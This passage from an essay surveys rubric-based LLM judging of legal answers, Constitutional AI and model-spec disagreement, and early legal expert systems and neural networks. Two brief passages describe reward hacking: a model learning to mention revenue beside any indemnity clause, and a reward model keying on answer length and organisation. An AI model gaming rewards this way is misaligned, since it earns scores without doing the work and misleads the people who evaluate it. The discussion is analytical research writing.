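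### Two large collections of legal criteria

*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 649 Chinese legal questions with 12,337 criteria, about 19 per question. Most questions came from people seeking legal advice, and the rest resemble exam questions. For each question, three legal experts independently wrote criteria worth between −10 and 10 points, and reviewers merged the results. Each expert earned between $44 and $74 per question, and the annotation cost about $154,000 in total.

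To prevent vague wording, the drafting rules require each criterion to be unambiguous, test one thing only, and allow only a yes or a no, with no judgment of degree. "Explains the risk adequately" would break the last of these rules. One question concerns a car that is subject to a repairer's lien (a right to keep the car until the owner pays the bill), a registered mortgage and a later pledge. An answer earns eight points for stating that the lien comes first and ten for giving the full order of priority. These criteria are about as definite as legal criteria can be. But the same rubric also rewards a clear structure, and the judge awarded nothing for it even though the printed answer was numbered and ended with a ranking of the three claims. The criterion also mentions a legal basis, so the judge may have withheld the points because the answer cited no articles of the Civil Code. A law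 teacher might still have given points for the structure.

Rules for drafting criteria can't remove every doubt, so the judge's instructions also contain rules of interpretation. If an answer's wording is too general, or if matching it to the criterion would take several steps of inference, the judge must treat the criterion as not met. If a criterion lists examples after "such as", an answer need not cover them all. Courts use similar rules to read statutes. In the supplier's case, a judge following the first rule would probably fail the answer that only tells the owner to think carefully. However, "too general" is no more precise than "adequately", so the instruction moves the difficulty to another vague term, as extra rules did in a rule base.

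To check how well the judge applied the criteria, Chen and colleagues had three legal experts score answers to 50 of the questions. The judge and an expert agreed on 79% of criteria, which leaves about four disagreements on a rubric of average length. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59. When models are ranked over many questions, most of these disagreements cancel out, and the judge and experts put 90% of pairs of models in the same order. The disagreements don't cancel out for a single answer, especially if one of the four criteria is worth ten points.

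Three other models, used as judges, ordered about 99% of pairs the same way as the main judge, so the ranking of models doesn't depend much on which judge produced it. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the ranking is right, because models that learned from similar text may read an open-textured word the same way.

Judges can also differ sharply when they use the same criteria. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 850 tasks from legal practice, with about 12,500 rubric items. The tasks include confused and emotional accounts by clients, who may say that somebody "defrauded" them when the legal elements of fraud are missing. Each task took experts about three hours to write and check. On the consultation tasks, scores from Gemini 3 Pro correlated with those of human experts at 0.86, but scores from GPT-5.1 at only 0.47. On case analysis, the two models were about equally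 close to the experts. Both models had the same rubrics, so much of the difference on consultation tasks evidently came from how each model read them.

### Criteria for a single task

Even so, criteria help a great deal when an expert writes them for the specific task. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed methods of grading open-ended legal answers, from law exams to tests of AI models, and searched the literature up to October 2026. Nagl concluded that giving an LLM judge a rubric made for the specific task does more than anything else to bring its marks close to those of human graders.

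Some of the clearest evidence comes from *GradeLegal*, a 2026 study of German law exams that Nagl reviews. Al Zubaer and colleagues had GPT-5 grade students' scripts with and without the examiners' materials, and measured agreement with a form of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Agreement rose from 0.31 to 0.60 on the criminal law scripts and from 0.58 to 0.91 on the public law scripts when GPT-5 had both a sample solution and a grading scheme rather than neither. The grading scheme contributed more than the sample solution. But there were only 16 public law scripts, and the same materials lowered the agreement of GPT-5.1. Nagl adds that studies measure agreement against different things, such as one professor's marks or the average of a panel, and seldom report how far the human graders agree with each other. *JudgmentBench* provides contrary evidence on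 one point, because attorneys in that study recovered the intended order of answers far better by comparing them than by scoring them against rubrics.

Task-specific criteria probably work because whoever writes them has already made the decision that a general criterion leaves open. The criterion "says that the limit exceeds a year's revenue" leaves a judge little to interpret. The objection to such substitutes in rule bases is that a programmer has no authority to adopt them. That objection is weaker here because an examiner has the authority to decide what a good answer to the exam must contain, and a lawyer working for a developer can decide what good advice to one supplier would include without deciding what "excessive" means for anyone else.

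The objection applies again if the rubric is used for training. The developer hopes that a model rewarded under this criterion will learn to compare a contract's limit with what the client can afford, but the model might instead learn to mention yearly revenue whenever it sees an indemnity clause. Either habit would earn the full five points on the supplier's contract, so the developer would have to test the model on other contracts to tell which one it had learned.

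High agreement can also be misleading. Nagl notes that coarser marks raise agreement partly by discarding information. Two lawyers who would give an explanation four and six points out of ten will agree if they can only mark it as present or absent, although their opinions of it still differ.

### Answers that the author did not foresee

Lawyers often reach different conclusions by sound reasoning, but a rubric usually follows the line of argument its author had in mind. In Germany this is a legal problem as well as a practical one. Under the case law Nagl describes, an examiner must not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons. The examiner may still give it fewer points than a stronger solution.

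Nagl uses a small example to show how hard this is to express in points. A rubric gives four points for question A and six for question B, and B arises only if the answer to A is yes. In Gardner's field, an exam about the ton of salt could use this rubric. Question A would be whether the buyer and seller made a contract, and question B what the seller owes for failing to deliver. Suppose one candidate finds a contract and does fairly well on both questions. Another argues, defensibly and very well, that the buyer's message was only an enquiry. If so, there is no contract and the candidate has no damages to discuss.

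| Candidate's view | Question A | Question B | Score out of 10 | Score out of the points available on that path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There was a contract | 3 of 4 | 4 of 6 | 70% | 70% |
| There was no contract | 4 of 4 | does not arise | 40% | 100% |

If the total stays at ten, the second candidate fails for omitting a step that their own sound reasoning had made unnecessary. Rescaling the total to four gives this short answer a perfect score, which puts it above an answer that dealt with twice as many questions. Marking question B "not applicable" is correct but leaves open which total to use. Nagl's solution is to give the alternative path its own steps, weighted so that equal performance earns equal credit even if one path is longer. For the salt, the examiner might add a question about whether the buyer can recover money already paid. Somebody has to set the weights by judging what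 performance on one path is worth on the other, because no formula does this automatically.

The rubric must also record why a step is missing. If the candidate denied the contract for a bad reason, the missing discussion of damages is a follow-on error, and German law forbids the examiner to count the same mistake twice. But if the exam also called for an alternative opinion in case the court did find a contract, the candidate still had to discuss damages. An LLM judge that checks only whether the discussion is missing can't tell these situations apart.

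Another remedy is to give credit for arguments instead of results. The criterion for question A would then be "weighs the wording of the message against the price and quantity in it", and both candidates could meet it. Existing rubrics often credit results. In one exam question collected by Chen and colleagues, a man receives somebody else's parcel by mistake and later refuses to return it. An answer earns seven points for denying that this is fraud and loses five for calling the refusal fraud. This rubric does no harm if the law is as clear as its writers evidently believed. An example from Shi and colleagues is more worrying. An answer lost points because it challenged a receipt only for fraud, while the rubric required an analysis of serious misunderstanding. The rubric gives a judge no reason to consider whether fraud was also arguable.

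A rubric that credits arguments is fairer to unforeseen answers than one that credits only results, but it is also more open-textured. A program can check a result almost mechanically, but deciding whether an argument really weighs the wording or only mentions it takes legal judgment.

### Full marks for failed judgments

A striking failure of an LLM judge with official criteria comes from Poland. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on the exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. In one part, candidates write a judgment in a given case. To pass this part, they need at least 50 of 100 points and no "cardinal", or fundamental, error. The exam's own committee marked the models' judgments, and then GPT-4o marked them using criteria from the committee's documents and the correct legal analysis.

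| Model that wrote the judgment | Total: committee | Total: GPT-4o | Legal provisions (of 30): committee | Legal provisions (of 30): GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee found fundamental errors in all three judgments. Bielik's was dated before the appeal it decided. Claude's misapplied several provisions and cited some that do not exist, and GPT-4.1's addressed a legal problem that was not in the case. GPT-4o gave the judgments high marks on the aspects where they had failed, though its marks for language were close to the committee's. The committee members admitted that the judgments had looked right to them too until they read them closely.

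Open texture explains only part of this. The criterion on legal provisions covered whether the laws cited were existing, necessary and applicable. People can argue about what is "necessary" or "applicable", but anyone with a copy of the statute could have checked whether a provision existed. GPT-4o applied that clear standard badly. Broad criteria made such a failure easy to miss. With 30 points under one heading, the judge could form a favourable general impression, whereas a criterion such as "cites no provision that does not exist" would have required a specific check.

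The study is also small, with three judgments and one judge, and GPT-4o was already an old model by late 2026, so it doesn't show that current judges would do as badly. Nagl recommends defining cardinal errors in the rubric in advance, with a deduction or a lower grade attached, but points out that nobody has tested whether this would have caught the Polish errors. Examiners also disagree about which errors are serious enough on their own to fail a paper.

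### Criteria that change during grading

There is evidence that people often don't know what their criteria mean until they see some answers, though the discussion so far has assumed that experts do, at least for the answers they had in mind. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine people who build products with language models as they wrote criteria and graded outputs. The model's task was to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each. The participants could choose criteria, mark outputs as good or bad, and see how well automatic checks matched their marks.

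Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. Some changes added criteria for outputs that were bad in ways the participant hadn't thought of, and others revised existing criteria. Two participants had required that everything the model picked out be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of it was. Another began to doubt the rule against hashtags after seeing that the model sometimes wrote "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

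This closely resembles Hart's account of why rules have a penumbra, since whoever banned hashtags had never considered a hashtag with its symbol removed. *Who Validates the Validators?* compares the participants with courts, whose criteria also never fully settle because new cases keep arriving. One participant acted like a judge bound by precedent, twice giving an output a bad mark only to stay consistent with earlier marks. The study was small, none of the work was legal, and participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so it can't show how much an experienced examiner's criteria would change.

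Chen and colleagues also used model outputs to revise their criteria. They ran a large, a medium and a small model from the same family on each question and looked for rubrics that failed to separate the models' answers or ranked them in the wrong order. Experts confirmed repairs to vague or overbroad criteria, and the researchers dropped questions whose rubrics still separated the models poorly. This is sensible quality control, but it assumes that the larger model usually gives the better legal answer, so a rubric that correctly scored the small model's answer highest would be flagged as faulty.

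Nagl handles changing criteria by versioning. The examiner settles the rubric before grading starts. If it turns out to have a defect, the examiner corrects it in a new version, documents the change, and re-marks every earlier script on the changed criteria, so the last candidate faces the same standard as the first. Versioning can't make the criteria final, and it suits exams better than training. An exam has a fixed set of scripts, while training is meant to change what the model writes, so new kinds of answer keep appearing. By the time somebody notices that a criterion needs correcting, the model has already learned from scores under the old version.

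### Principles for every conversation

Developers also write principles that apply to all of a model's conversations. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method uses a list of such principles, called a constitution. A model criticises and revises answers using one principle at a time, and later judges which of two answers follows a principle better. The revisions and judgments are then used as training data. Other developers publish a model specification, which sets out how their models should behave. Developers who write such texts are in a similar position to legislators, because they know neither the facts nor the answers in advance.

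*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how far models agree on what such principles require. It adapted 56 principles from Claude's constitution and had five openly available models judge whether answers in real conversations complied with each. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For one of these, about showing a desire solely for humanity's benefit, the figure was more than 85%.

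They summarised disagreement with Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of verdicts splits:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of judges who gave verdict y. When all five judges agree, D is 0. With yes-or-no verdicts and logarithms to base 2, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. Under this measure, any split counts as a problem with the principle or its readers, regardless of which side is right.

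The figures probably overstate how badly the principles would work in training, because He and colleagues turned instructions to choose the better of two answers into requirements that each answer had to meet on its own. A judge can often tell which of two replies to a request for a recipe shows more concern for humanity, or can at least pick one. It makes much less sense to ask whether a single recipe shows "a desire solely for humanity's benefit". They also observe that Constitutional AI has no step for checking whether a principle is relevant, which may explain some of the disagreement.

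They borrow two remedies from law. The first is to give every judge the same strategy for interpreting a principle. They tried twelve, including a narrow reading that keeps to the text and a broad one that follows its purpose. On the five most disputed principles, judges without a strategy disagreed the most or nearly the most. Many strategies reduced disagreement on some principles, but only a few did on others. The second remedy is to rewrite a principle repeatedly until different ways of reading it lead to the same verdict, much as an agency clarifies a vague statute. Both remedies made judgments significantly more consistent. But courts aim for more than consistency. If every judge reads "harm" narrowly, they may all overlook an emotional injury that the principle's author meant to include.

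For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) deliberately generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph saying that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs, without any caveats. Twelve models answered, and in more than 70,000 cases their answers diverged substantially.

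The researchers then tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, with three models from different companies as judges. All five models failed the check in 0.7% of cases where their answers were similar, and in 9.7% of cases where their answers differed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them. Zhang and colleagues inspected these cases and found principles that contradicted each other. In other cases, very different answers all passed, and the specification gave no guidance on which was better.

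Contradiction is a separate defect from open texture. A specification can require both helpfulness and honesty in clear words and still not settle what to do about the paragraph for the board. Ranking the principles could resolve that, as a constitution prevails over an ordinary statute, but it wouldn't stop judges from reading the same words differently. Each pair of judges agreed on only about 70% of verdicts, and chance-corrected agreement among all three was 0.42. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to different interpretations of the principles. Their requests were deliberately hard, so ordinary use would produce fewer such cases. Even in a random sample of the requests, all five models passed about three times out of four.

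### Decided cases and flags for unforeseen answers

Experts who can't say in advance what a criterion means can still decide particular cases. For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But...* (2024), Cheong, Xia and colleagues held workshops in which 20 legal experts considered realistic requests for legal advice and discussed how a language model ought to respond to each. The experts mostly preferred that a model help people find the right questions and relevant information rather than give definitive legal judgments. Working from cases brought out details that a general rule about legal advice would probably have missed. But the researchers then sorted the experts' reasons into four general dimensions, such as the user's attributes and the nature of the query. Like the dimensions in HYPO, these show what to compare between cases, but not how much each difference matters.

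A rubric can also keep example cases alongside the criteria they explain. For "explains the risk adequately", the lawyer could keep one answer that passed, one that narrowly failed, and a line on what separated them. A judge would then compare a new answer with both, roughly as Gardner's program compared facts with stored examples. Two participants in *Who Validates the Validators?* similarly wanted to add their graded outputs to the judge's instructions. He et al. point out that courts keep their readings of a statute stable by following earlier decisions, while the AI training methods they examined have nothing comparable. Stored examples would probably help most with answers close to them. They would not settle which differences matter when an answer resembles both examples, and nobody seems to have measured the benefit for legal rubrics.

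For the rest, Nagl proposes sending doubtful answers to a person. The judge should flag an answer that takes an approach not in the rubric, contradicts itself, or comes close to the pass mark. It should be able to mark a criterion as met, not met, uncertain, or not applicable. It should also quote the passage that earned each point, and ordinary code should check that the quotation appears in the answer. This would show a person where judgment is needed, as the old programs did by default.

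Just as Gardner's program could take a hard question for an easy one, a judge can mistake an original, defensible argument for an ordinary error and so not flag it. Nagl therefore recommends testing a judge before use with answers that deliberately take a different but defensible path, and found no automatic grader of legal answers that anyone had tested in this way. Flags also take up expert time. In one calculus exam that Nagl cites, people had to mark about 70% of the items before the combined marking was as accurate as human marking. Flags add little work in an exam, where an examiner has to read every script anyway, but a developer scoring millions of outputs could send only a small sample to lawyers.

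## Tacit knowledge: what experts can do but cannot state

Rules and rubrics both require an expert to put a standard into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that people often can't do this. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can find a friend's face in a crowd, but they can't describe it well enough for a stranger to find it as reliably. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. A lawyer who reads the software supplier's contract may sense that the indemnity clause is dangerous before working out which words make it so, and may never be able to explain the feeling.

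### Other reasons for a missing rule

A rule base can lack a rule for simpler reasons. The lawyer may know that this customer always opens with a high limit and halves it for anyone who complains. The lawyer could say so in one sentence, but a knowledge engineer who asks only about the clause won't hear it. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), calls such knowledge "relational" because it stays unspoken only when people keep secrets from each other or assume that the listener already knows.

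Collins separates this from bodily skill, such as riding a bicycle, and from "collective" knowledge, which people acquire only by living among others who have it. Lawyers need little bodily skill, but their sense of how far they can push a particular court, or of what a trade regards as a normal clause, seems to be collective. It changes as the group changes, so even a rule that captured it perfectly would go out of date.

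An expert may also give a full and sincere answer that is wrong. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by inferring a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would.

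Choosing stockings isn't expert work, and a lawyer has better grounds for most remarks about a contract than the shoppers had for theirs. But a mistaken explanation is worse for an engineer building a rule base than no explanation, because the engineer gets a clear, confidently stated rule and has no reason to keep asking.

### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

In 1977, Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist whose group at Stanford built several early expert systems for science and medicine, described knowledge acquisition as the field's bottleneck. A computer could run any number of rules, but each rule took time from an engineer and from an expert who had other work to do. People later used the term "bottleneck" for two different problems. One is that extracting knowledge is slow, and more hours will help with that. The other is that experts can't state some of what they know, and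 more hours of the same questions won't produce that knowledge or correct an expert's sincere mistake.

Some expertise was captured well in software. *Knowledge Science and Technology* (Gaines, 2000) describes how the drug company Eli Lilly built a program to monitor its fermentation plant, previously the job of an employee named Phil. His colleagues called the program "Phil in a box", and within a few weeks Phil was satisfied that it reached the same conclusions as he did from the same data. It took over that part of his job, which freed 40 hours of his time each month, and it paged Phil or an assistant whenever it detected a problem or its conclusion was uncertain.

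The conditions were unusually favorable because the program worked from the same data that Phil used, and one person could say whether it was right. A lawyer who values an injury claim also relies on things nobody has entered in a database, such as a phone call with the other side and an impression of how the injured person would come across in court.

### Interviews, thinking aloud and corrections

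Engineers usually interviewed experts. Interviews capture only what the expert can state and the engineer thinks to ask about, so they cover the main points of a subject well but often miss things so familiar that neither person mentions them. Experts also tend to describe how a case ought to go. A lawyer explaining indemnities may give an orderly account of liability, limits and insurance, although in practice she first checks who drafted the contract.

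One way round this is to have the expert work on a real case and say aloud whatever comes to mind. Psychologists call the transcript a protocol. Donald Waterman, who later built LDS at RAND, had worked with Allen Newell on programs to analyse such transcripts (ML Anthology lists their joint papers from 1971 and 1973). K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, the method's main defenders, argued that people can report what they are attending to at the moment, but can report little about a skill they have practised until it is automatic. A lawyer might say, "Five million. They turn over two. No, that's far too much." From this an engineer learns which facts the lawyer used and in what order, which an interview might have got wrong. The engineer still doesn't learn why five million is "far too much", or whether three million would be.

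The expert can also correct the answers of a rough version of the program. People find it easier to recognise a mistake than to list in advance everything that would prevent it. A lawyer who sees a warning about an uninsured risk may object that the supplier's parent company has insurance covering it, a possibility that had not come up before. Corrections can also show that lawyers have misdescribed how they decide, because a lawyer who rejects the advice their own stated rule produces isn't following that rule.

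But experts can correct the system only on cases that somebody tries. An expert can also be sure that an answer is wrong without knowing which rule to change. The engineer then has to guess, and a guess that fixes one case may cause errors in others.

### LDS and the price of a claim

LDS was an attempt to encode unwritten legal expertise as rules. In a product liability claim, a person seeks compensation for harm caused by a defective product. The parties usually want to know what the claim is worth as a settlement, and no statute gives a figure. Waterman and Peterson modelled how professionals arrive at one to study how changes in legal doctrine would affect settlement strategies.

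Waterman and Peterson (1981), in *Models of Legal Decisionmaking*, studied lawyers and claims adjusters, who evaluate and negotiate claims for insurers. They collected information from these professionals about how they actually operate at each stage of a settlement, and turned it into if-then rules arranged in decision trees. The rules determined how far a case would go towards the courtroom and, if it settled, for how much. They worked in chains, and changing one material fact could lead the program to a different chain. *Evaluating Civil Claims* (Waterman and Peterson, 1985) describes a large set of rules that filled in a schema, which is a framework for the facts and issues of a case.

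An invented miniature shows where the difficulty lies:

1. IF a defect in the product caused the injury, THEN the maker is liable for the losses.
2. IF the maker is liable AND the injured person was partly to blame, THEN reduce the value by that person's share of the blame.

If a claimant lost $100,000 and bears 20% of the blame, the claim is worth $80,000. Any lawyer could state the rules behind this calculation, but setting the share at 20% takes expertise. An adjuster who has handled hundreds of ladder accidents may settle on that figure within minutes and still be unable to explain well why it isn't 30%. The engineer can add rules about wet shoes and warning labels, but each rule also needs a number, and the adjuster has probably never thought in those numbers.

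Waterman and Peterson proposed checking the model either by having litigators review the patterns of rules, which the engineers would then modify, or by comparing the model's settlement decisions with actual settlements. Review is good at finding omissions but poor at catching mistaken self-reports, because a litigator who misdescribes how the work is done will probably approve a rule that repeats the description. Actual settlements are the better test because they don't depend on anyone's description.

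In 1981 they presented this comparison as a possibility and concluded only that rules can describe at least some aspects of the settlement process. By 1985 they held more confidently that a rule-based model can capture much of the richness and flexibility of legal reasoning. They also recommended LDS for generating hypotheses about how litigators settle claims, which seems the safer use because an explicit rule is a useful hypothesis even if it turns out to be false. LDS had little obvious effect on practice. In *New Tools for Reducing Civil Litigation Expenses*, Peterson listed rule-based modelling among four computer methods that insurers and law firms might try, most of which had not yet spread widely.

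### What barristers valued

The British Nationality Act team worked from a statute and found the elicitation problem "almost entirely absent". This was true of their system, but it does not show that written law contains most of what a lawyer knows.

Leith and John Morison interviewed practising barristers for *The Barrister's World*, a book prompted by curiosity about what legal research lawyers actually do. The interviews suggest that barristers did much less research than one would imagine. They valued procedural knowledge above knowledge of substantive law (the rules on who owes what to whom), because knowing procedure helped them get something done for a client. One reviewer, who had taught a substantive subject for many years, was apparently somewhat shocked to learn this.

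The barristers were also concerned with facts, judges and solicitors, which a program containing the whole of the Nationality Act would not cover. One said that a lawyer needs to know the law, "but however fancy your arguments on promissory estoppel, if the guy is lying" they won't help. (Promissory estoppel is a doctrine that can hold people to their promises.) The same barrister warned that judges soon tire of an advocate who turns up every day with five or six authorities, and that solicitors then stop sending work. Another thought that the success of almost every case depended on the judge.

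Written law mattered a lot in some fields. A barrister who handled licensing cases never went to court without the standard reference book, because courts had defined every word of the statute and breweries would pay to argue the smallest point. The interview answers also come from advocates, who mostly see disputes that somebody thought worth fighting. An official who registers births would have answered differently. So the interviews show that the Nationality Act team had left out much of what barristers are paid to do, but they don't refute the team's work.

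It is unclear whether any of this knowledge was tacit. The barristers told their interviewers clearly about tired judges and lying clients, but nobody building a legal expert system had asked about them. A knowledge engineer could have written a rule against citing six authorities in the County Court. The part that is hard to state is more likely how to apply this knowledge, such as how to notice, in the middle of an argument, that the judge has heard enough.

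### Split-Up and the weights nobody could state

In November 1991, a Family Court judge in Melbourne asked John Zeleznikow and Andrew Stranieri to build what became Split-Up, an Australian system on dividing property after divorce. They write in *Using soft computing to model discretionary decision-making in the Split Up system* that they were reluctant at first because judges had so much discretion. They never attempted the part of the Act on children's welfare, which they thought too open-textured to model.

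A judge dividing property first determines which assets the court can distribute, called the common pool, and then what percentage each party gets. Researchers interviewed Renata Alexander, a lawyer with over twenty years at the Legal Aid Commission of Victoria, about the common pool. Turning the transcripts into rules was slow and cumbersome. They then encouraged Alexander to draw her conversation with an imaginary client as a graph, with arrows linking each point to what follows from it. Thirteen one-hour sessions produced 51 graphs with 230 nodes, or about 18 nodes an hour. The improvement came from letting the expert record her own knowledge, which fits the idea that much of the difficulty lay in translating what she said into rules.

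The percentage was harder because the Family Law Act lists relevant factors, such as each party's contributions and future needs, without giving their weights, and judges weight them differently. Zeleznikow and Stranieri doubted that experts' estimates would match the real weights when so many factors depended on each other. They also drew on legal realism, the theory that judges decide for reasons they can't articulate or don't put in the judgment, then find a rule to justify the result. If that is right, a judge asked for the weights would justify the decision rather than describe how they reached it.

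They therefore took the factors from experts and learned many of the weights from decided cases. Stranieri and Zeleznikow count 94 factors in *Knowledge Discovery for Decision Support in Law* (2000); the earlier paper had 99. They kept the 103 judgments that dealt only with property from a set of 400 unreported ones, and two people extracted the facts by hand.

By the usual rules of thumb, finding patterns among 94 factors would take tens of thousands of cases. The experts made 103 cases enough, or nearly enough, by arranging the factors in a hierarchy. For example, years married and years living together before marriage combine into the length of the marriage, which feeds into past contributions. Past contributions, future needs and the couple's wealth then feed into the percentage. The hierarchy divided the problem into 35 smaller ones. Neural networks learned 20 of them from the cases,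 and experts' rules covered the other 15. Most of the networks were small, with only a few inputs. The developers could also leave childless marriages out of the examples for factors concerning children, so those marriages no longer left gaps in the data.

The method could recover weights that no judge had stated, but only for factors that the experts had named. The experts believed that their list omitted few useful factors, but the networks could not test this because they were built on the experts' hierarchy. The facts also came from written judgments. If a judge had reduced a husband's share out of dislike for his manner in court without saying so, the networks would have had to attribute the reduction to something else.

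Stranieri and Zeleznikow tested Split-Up partly by having eight lawyers predict the outcome of the same three cases. Stranieri, Zeleznikow and colleagues (1999), in *A hybrid rule*, called the results favourable. The later paper adds that some of Split-Up's inferences were quite at odds with the lawyers', most likely because it had so few training cases. Three cases are too few to establish how good the program was. Judges, mediators and family lawyers also tried it and liked it. Most of them singled out the hierarchy of factors, the part that experts had been able to state, as a source of knowledge about how to make such a decision systematically.

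### Explanations that do not depend on the method

A network that outputs "65%" gives no reason for the figure, and lawyers would be unlikely to accept it without one. Split-Up supplied reasons using a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who argued in 1958 that arguments in every field share the same structure. Zeleznikow and Stranieri used four parts of the scheme: the claim, which is the assertion being made; the data, which are the facts offered for it; the warrant, which is the principle that leads from the data to the claim; and the backing, which is the authority for the warrant, in law usually a statute or a precedent.

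In one of their examples, the claim is that the husband is likely to receive 65% of the property. The data are that he contributed much more than the wife, that their future needs are similar, and that the couple is of average wealth. The warrant is that the law rewards past contributions and takes future needs into account if they are significant. A user who questioned the 65% would first see the data. If the user doubted that the husband had contributed much more, the program would turn to a second argument, which has that statement as its claim and his direct, indirect and homemaking contributions as its data. If the user accepted the data but not the reasoning, the program would display the warrant and then the backing.

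Supporting a claim with a warrant is a sensible way to present legal advice, and it works the same whether a rule or a network produced the claim. The warrant explains why past contributions should matter, but because it would be the same in either case, it can't show that the network gave them that importance. The developers acknowledged this, calling the explanation a rationalisation and comparing it to what judges do when they write up a decision. A user who is convinced by the argument learns that 65% can be defended, which is useful in court, but not how the program reached that figure.

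### Right answers from the wrong conditions

Split-Up still needed experts to choose and arrange the factors. In the early 1990s, some researchers hoped to avoid this step by giving a neural network decided cases with every available fact included. *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (Bench-Capon, 1993) tested whether a network that decides cases correctly has also learned the conditions that make those decisions correct.

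Nobody could answer this for a real area of law whose conditions were unknown, since there would be nothing to compare the network with. Bench-Capon therefore invented a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant had to meet six conditions:

1. be of pensionable age, 60 for a woman and 65 for a man;
2. have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years;
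3. be married to the patient;
4. not be absent from the United Kingdom;
5. have no more than £3,000 in capital;
6. live within a set distance of the hospital if the patient is staying there, or beyond that distance if the patient only attends as an out-patient.

A program generated 2,400 training cases, each with 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones. Half the cases met every condition. The other half fell into six equal groups, each designed to fail one condition, with the other facts chosen at random. Bench-Capon trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers of simple units between the inputs and the output), and tested them on 2,000 new cases. The networks were right in 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of cases, respectively.

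Bench-Capon then varied one condition at a time. When an applicant met the other five conditions, two of the networks awarded the benefit at almost any age, even to small children. Age had some effect in the network with three hidden layers, but its thresholds for men and women were far too low and were 15 years apart instead of five. The condition about distance had almost no effect in any of the three networks.

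They could do so well without two of the six conditions because an applicant who failed one usually failed others too. Suppose that a network has learned *k* of the conditions, and that an applicant with random facts fails any given condition half the time. Of the 1,200 ineligible cases, the network will wrongly accept about

200 × (6 − *k*) / 2^*k*

The formula adds up the cases designed to fail each unlearned condition, 200 per condition, and halves the total for every learned condition, since those cases might also fail it by accident. The network misses 500 cases with one learned condition, 200 with two, and 25 with four, which is 99% accuracy on 2,400 cases.

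When Bench-Capon tested the networks on cases in which every ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition, accuracy fell to 72–77%. A network that had learned four conditions perfectly and ignored the other two would have scored 83%, so the networks had also learned somewhat imprecise versions of the conditions they did pick up.

Training on such near-misses helped. The networks with one and two hidden layers now scored about 98% on them, though the one with three never got much above 80% in training. The age thresholds for men and women differed by the correct five years, but both were still 15 years too low. On the original test cases, the two successful networks scored about 99%, almost exactly as before, so the ordinary test could not show whether a network had ignored age or roughly learned it.

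Bench-Capon therefore concluded that a high success rate doesn't prove that a network's rationale is sound, and that only somebody with independent knowledge of the subject can judge whether it is. The network with the best score may not have the best rationale. Bench-Capon thought that real claims might resemble the near-misses, since people rarely apply for a benefit they have no hope of getting, but warned against relying on this without knowing the subject.

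### Later replications

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software, 50 times for each set-up. They also tried 50,000 training cases, in case the original had simply used too few, and built separate tests for the conditions on age and distance. These are the average accuracies of the network with one hidden layer:

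| Training cases | Ordinary test | Age condition | Distance condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99% | 52% | 50% |
| 2,400 near-misses | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 60% | 64% |
| 50,000 near-misses | 99.6% | 99% | 97% |

After training on 2,400 ordinary cases, the network did about as well as chance on the two conditions. Training on twenty times as many ordinary cases helped less than replacing the original ones with near-misses. When Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant facts, networks learned both conditions almost perfectly, even from ordinary cases. So these networks could represent the conditions, but in the full problem they could get nearly every ordinary case right without using them.

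The same thing happened with real law. A simplified version of the Dutch rules on when somebody must repair damage they caused has ten yes-or-no facts, which give 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 examples, covering about a third of those cases, were right 98% to 99% of the time on ordinary tests. One condition for the duty to repair is that the act can be imputed to the person, for instance because it was their fault. When only this condition failed, the network with three hidden layers still wrongly predicted a duty in 87.5% of cases. Steging, Renooij, Bench-Capon and colleagues have since released datasets from both domains for further experiments in *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*.

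This was an easier case than tacit knowledge, because the researchers wrote the conditions down before they started. The data contained no mistakes and the conditions never changed, yet networks still reached 99% accuracy without learning all of them. These networks were tiny, and a language model that already knows a lot of law would be unlikely to award a pension to a child. But a larger model can also score highly without learning every condition. Suppose that lawyers judge many answers about indemnities, and that the answers that overlook a missing insurance policy are usually also short and badly organised. A reward model could then predict nearly all of the lawyers' choices from length and organisation.

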